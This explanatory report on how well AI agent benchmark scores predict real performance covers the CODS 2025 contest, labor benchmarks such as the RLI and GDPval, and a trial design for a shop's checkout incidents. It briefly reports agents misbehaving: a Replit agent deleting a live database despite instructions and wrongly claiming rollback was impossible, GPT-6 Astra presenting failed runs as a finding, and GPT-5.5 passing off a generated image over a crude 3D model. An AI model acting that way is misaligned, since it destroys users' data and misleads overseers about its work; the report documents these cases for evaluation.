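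The shop can remove passwords before storage, replace customers' names with consistent codes and restrict access to the originals. It can also delete screenshots sooner than the records of permissions and changes, which are smaller and usually less sensitive. Each deletion limits what an auditor can establish later. If the shop deletes everything after 30 days, it can't answer an auditor who asks three months later about the payment configuration. If it keeps the approval and the old and new settings, it can show who authorised the change, but perhaps not what the agent saw before making it.

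## Whether scores predict performance on new tasks and in use

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance on tasks or in settings other than those used to produce it. Even a complete audit record of an agent handling 100 benchmark incidents correctly does not establish how it will handle the next 100 in a shop's own systems. Evaluators usually measure predictive validity by ranking agents on two sets of tasks and calculating how closely the rankings agree.

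### Comparing two rankings of five agents

Suppose five agents attempt a public set of incidents and then a hidden set.

| Agent | Public score | Public rank | Hidden score | Hidden rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 1 | 64% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 78% | 2 | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 71% | 3 | 58% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 66% | 4 | 41% | 5 | 1 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 49% | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* agents, no ties and a difference in rank of $d_i$ for agent *i*,

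$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

A correlation of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random rankings of five agents would agree at least this well one time in 15. With so few agents, one agent's result can also change the correlation greatly. If agent A had come last on the hidden set and the other four had each moved up one place, ρ would have been 0, even though those four kept their order.

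The correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so it doesn't show that these agents scored an average of 15 percentage points lower on the hidden set.

### The CODS 2025 contest

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for real entrants. AssetOpsBench has 141 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, such as listing the faults that a cooling machine's temperature sensors can detect or working out which repair orders to combine in one maintenance visit.

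All teams had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B. In the planning track, they could change how the agent divided a job into steps, and in the execution track they could change how it carried out the steps. The public leaderboard used 11 tasks and the final evaluation used 11 others. Teams never saw the questions in either set, but they received scores and feedback on the public set during the contest.

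Of 149 registered teams, 24 had a public score above zero and 11 completed both tracks, so the correlations cover far fewer teams than registered.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Correlation of public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 (p = 0.71) |

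An appendix to the paper gives a lower planning correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.04) but doesn't state the number of teams. With 11 teams, a correlation of 0.62 would have about that p-value, so the figure probably covers only the teams that completed both tracks. Under either correlation, public planning scores were a useful guide to the hidden ranking, but they overstated the level of performance by about 11 points.

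In execution, the public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. With only 11 tasks, the leader's drop amounts to three tasks and the two teams' gains to two tasks each.

The hidden set was also a fairly limited test of performance on new tasks. The questions listed in the paper are mostly about the same cooling machines, with changes such as a different date range or type of sensor, although the paper describes the set as covering unseen classes of equipment. A weak correlation on such similar questions could mean that execution skill carries over very poorly even to slightly changed tasks, or that 11 tasks are too few to rank these teams.

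The official ranking also depended on how the score's components were scaled and weighted. One component, meant to count for 10% of the score, ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale as the others would have reversed the top two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

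### How a useful test can show no correlation

Suppose each entrant has a fixed ability that is the same on both sets, so the public test measures exactly the right thing. Each score also includes some luck. If abilities vary between entrants with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and luck adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_E$ to each score, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is about

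$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

An entrant with a 55% chance of passing each of 11 tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{11}} = 0.15$$

or 15 percentage points. The expected correlation then depends on how different the entrants are:

| Standard deviation of entrants' abilities | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.10 |
| 15 points | 0.50 |
| 30 points | 0.80 |

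With 13 entrants and an expected correlation of 0.10, an observed correlation of −0.13 or lower would occur nearly a quarter of the time. The same test could look excellent if the agents include both strong and weak ones, and useless if they are all similar in ability.

The contest's entrants may well have been similar, because they shared a model and the rules limited which code they could edit. In the planning track, an entry equivalent to the organisers' starter template tied for the highest public score. But planning used equally few tasks and still produced a clear correlation. Either the planning entrants differed more or execution skill carries over less well, and the contest's results aren't enough to tell which.

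The correlation between public execution scores and hidden performance has a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45, which excludes a very good forecast but allows a moderately useful one. Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public scores give no information about hidden performance is therefore too strong.

Repeated runs would help show whether noise or the change of tasks made the public and hidden rankings differ. An evaluator could run every entry twice on the public set. If the two resulting rankings disagreed, the test would be too noisy to rank these entrants. If they agreed closely with each other but not with the hidden ranking, the change of tasks would be the more likely cause.

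### A proposal to rank by predictive validity

Patel also led the position paper *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, in which Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards should rank agents partly by how well their results hold up on other tasks. They describe three tests:

- **Held-out tasks.** The evaluator splits a benchmark at random and compares rankings on the two parts. Good agreement is weak evidence, because the tasks are so alike.
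- **Another subset.** The evaluator ranks agents on five of AssetOpsBench's six subsets and checks the ranking on the sixth, then repeats this for each subset. Some subsets cover a kind of equipment, such as hydraulic pumps, and others a kind of task, such as rule logic.
- **Altered tasks.** The evaluator rewords the request, renames equipment, shifts dates or adds irrelevant information.

In the checkout example, the second test would mean ranking agents on database and network faults, then checking whether the top-ranked agents also did best on payment faults.

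The proposed score for a configuration *c* starts from its average result $\bar Y_c$ and subtracts two penalties:

$$PV(c) = \alpha \bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_{c} - \gamma\, IQR_c$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is how much the configuration's rank varies across the tests, and $IQR_c$ is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores on individual tasks. The weights α, β and γ have not yet been fitted. The IQR penalty works badly if tasks are scored only as pass or fail. An agent that passes 76% of tasks has an IQR of 0, but one that passes 74% has an IQR of 1, the largest possible. An agent that passes only 20% also has an IQR of 0.

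The paper commits to treating its position as refuted if an experiment does not meet certain conditions. One condition is that rankings on the original and new tasks correlate below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. Another is that the top ten under the new method overlaps with the old top ten by less than 0.85, measured as the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists.

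Both conditions are easy to meet. Short, noisy tests would keep the correlation below 0.85 even if abilities carried over perfectly, and replacing a single agent in the top ten reduces the overlap to 9/11, or 0.82. Meeting the conditions would therefore support the proposal only mildly, while failing to meet them would be strong evidence against it.

Patel and colleagues say that all their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, and that they have no data connecting rankings to results in use, such as how often operators override the agent or how many incidents it prevents. The lack of data on results in use matters most to a buyer, since an agent could keep its rank across all six subsets and still be unhelpful to maintenance staff.

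There is some evidence that performance can change sharply within one field. On PHMForge, a benchmark for predicting equipment failures, a leading agent passed 84.1% of tasks about bearings but only 42.7% of similar tasks about motors. Rewriting requests in the vaguer style of a machine operator lowered the agent's success rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. Other agents might have lost as much, so these figures don't show whether the agents' ranking would change. For planning, the 42.7% rate is still the relevant one for a factory that mostly runs motors.

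### Tests with an outside standard of acceptance

Another approach is to make the benchmark closely resemble the work, so that less forecasting is needed. TheAgentCompany simulates a small software company with 175 tasks. Agents can use its code repository and shared files, and can question simulated colleagues over chat. The best agent finished about 30% of the tasks in 2025. The benchmark tests whether agents can get information from colleagues, which most benchmarks omit, but it still measures completion by its own checkpoints.

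In OpenAI's GDPval, experts from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. When GDPval was released in 2025, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half the comparisons. The model receives a full description of the task and the files it needs, and submits its work once, so the test leaves out most of the work of finding out what a client wants and revising a draft.

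The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, which in total took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. One project is to redesign an engagement ring with a different stone and produce a 3D model and realistic images. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

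That rate has risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2.5% for the best agent at release and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 by mid-2026. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The benchmark has 240 projects, so the last two scores differ by one project, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

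Part of the rise between release and mid-2026 may come from a better harness. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, professional software and a second agent that criticised each draft. It also capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of about $580 for the professional's work. Most attempts cost less than the cap, but a buyer would also have to pay someone to find the good results.

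The RLI also provides a clear example of a measure that predicts rankings much better than levels. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, it still ranked agents well, with a correlation of 0.90, but greatly overstated how often they succeeded:

| Model | Automation rate, human evaluators | Automation rate, automated judge |
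|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to see that the model itself was crude.

Longer projects were no harder for agents on the RLI, but on OSWorld 2.0 agents fully completed a smaller share of tasks as the tasks got longer. Agents could finish some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but not some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that finishes some long tasks will be reliable on short ones.

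Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*: the RLI, GDPval, and APEX-Agents, which has tasks in banking, law and consulting. They expect progress on all three to correlate with practical usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that agents could take over whole occupations. For instance, the RLI tests whether an agent can produce a good file, but not whether it can keep a checkout service running while customers use it.

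Results also vary greatly between these tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on APEX-Agents, more than three times its RLI result, although both tests involve hours of professional work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the top score on APEX-Agents, 75.5%, but the two models' margins of error overlap.

Researchers also disagree about which work to sample. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as they say GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their GDPx has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. This selection suits tracking the most advanced models, but a property company would learn more from GDPval because GDPx deliberately leaves out real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx overall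 but does poorly at software engineering, so even a buyer in a field that GDPx covers needs the results for that field.

### An employer that tested its own work

Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for employees.

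Despite that score, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Like partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, the 65% doesn't show how much the missing parts matter.

The 65% average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. It is more useful to know that agents are ready for this task but not for the others, yet an employer could easily conclude from the average that agents aren't ready.

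Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, met the employee standard. A top general ranking was therefore a poor guide to whether this employer could hand over its work. Eleven tasks at one research organisation can't show how the models would do elsewhere, but other employers can copy the method.

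### What happens when companies use agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases in detail. It found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Teams said reliability was their biggest difficulty in development.

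Unlike these agents, those tested on OSWorld 2.0 can make hundreds of tool calls per task with nobody correcting them. A person who intervenes every ten steps can catch mistakes that would ruin such a run, so the benchmark may understate what the agent and the person achieve together. The survey dates from 2025, and many teams probably allow longer runs now because agents have improved so much.

Even when an agent does more work, the company may not get much more of what it wants. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

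At the top of that range, a team would do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or a little over twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra code may have made each release better. But people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and test the product, and faster coding can leave more work waiting for them. An agent's success rate on coding tasks could therefore be accurate and still poorly predict how much more software a company will ship. The same could happen at a shop if an agent diagnosed incidents in minutes but its repairs waited hours for approval.

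Failures in production can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a project run by Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he told it to make no further changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent also told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

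The incident proves that an agent can delete a database, and it was a good reason to change the agent's permissions, but it doesn't show how often agents do this. Ten deletions in 10,000 runs with access to live data would be a rate of 0.1%, which would rule out most uses, whereas ten in 10 million would be a thousand times rarer. Public reports rarely include the number of runs. They also miss failures that companies keep quiet or never notice, and a popular agent will be the subject of more reports than an obscure one with the same failure rate. A company can avoid these problems in its own records by counting every run.

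### A trial on the company's own tasks

The shop can get much better evidence of how the agent would handle its checkout incidents by testing it on past ones. It could start with 50, chosen at random from the kinds it wants to hand over. If its engineers pick the ones they remember, the sample will probably contain too many dramatic failures and too few routine problems such as mistyped addresses.

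For each incident, the agent gets the logs and settings as they were when the alert arrived. The shop has to remove the later discussion, the final repair and any notes that name the cause. The agent has no write access at this stage. It investigates and proposes a repair, along with a way to check and undo it.

Engineers who didn't work on the incident then decide whether they would accept the agent's proposal. They should also judge the proposals that colleagues made at the time, with all proposals in the same format and without names, so that they can't hold the agent to a different standard. The shop can then fairly compare the agent's acceptance rate with that of its engineers. If engineers accept only 85% of one another's first proposals, it makes little sense to demand 100% from the agent.

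The shop should write down the threshold before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to settle for whatever the agent achieved. Suppose it wants to be confident that engineers would accept more than 80% of the agent's proposals. An agent with a true acceptance rate of 80% would get at least 45 of 50 proposals accepted about 5% of the time, so 45 is a reasonable threshold. Forty-one acceptances, or 82%, would be only weak evidence that the true rate is above 80%.

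Serious failures need a separate and much stricter limit, which the shop can base on what a failure would cost it. Examples are a proposal that deletes paid orders or switches off fraud screening. If the true rate of serious failures is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of *q* at which that chance is 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

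| Runs with no serious failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Fifty runs without a serious failure are therefore consistent with a serious failure in about one of every 17 incidents. Even 300 such runs are consistent with a rate as high as about 1%, or five serious failures a year for a company with 500 incidents a year. If one of the 300 runs ends in a serious failure, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need around 475 runs with only that one failure to bring it back to about 1%.

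The runs also have to be different enough to count separately. Running 30 incidents ten times each produces 300 runs, but if the agent either always or never fails on a given incident, the repeats add no information and the bound is still 9.5%.

An agent that passes without write access has shown it can diagnose incidents and propose good repairs. The test doesn't show whether it can carry out a repair, notice when one fails, or undo it. The shop can test those abilities next on a copy of its systems, and then on live incidents where an engineer approves each change. New incidents also help check the earlier results, because nobody can accidentally leave the answer in the files.

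A shop with two checkout incidents a month would need more than 12 years to collect 300. It can reach that number sooner by creating realistic variants of past incidents, although these are limited by what its engineers can imagine going wrong. It can also limit the damage from a failure. If the agent is permitted to edit the checkout configuration but not to delete orders or change fraud screening, the shop can accept a looser bound on how often the agent makes a bad choice.
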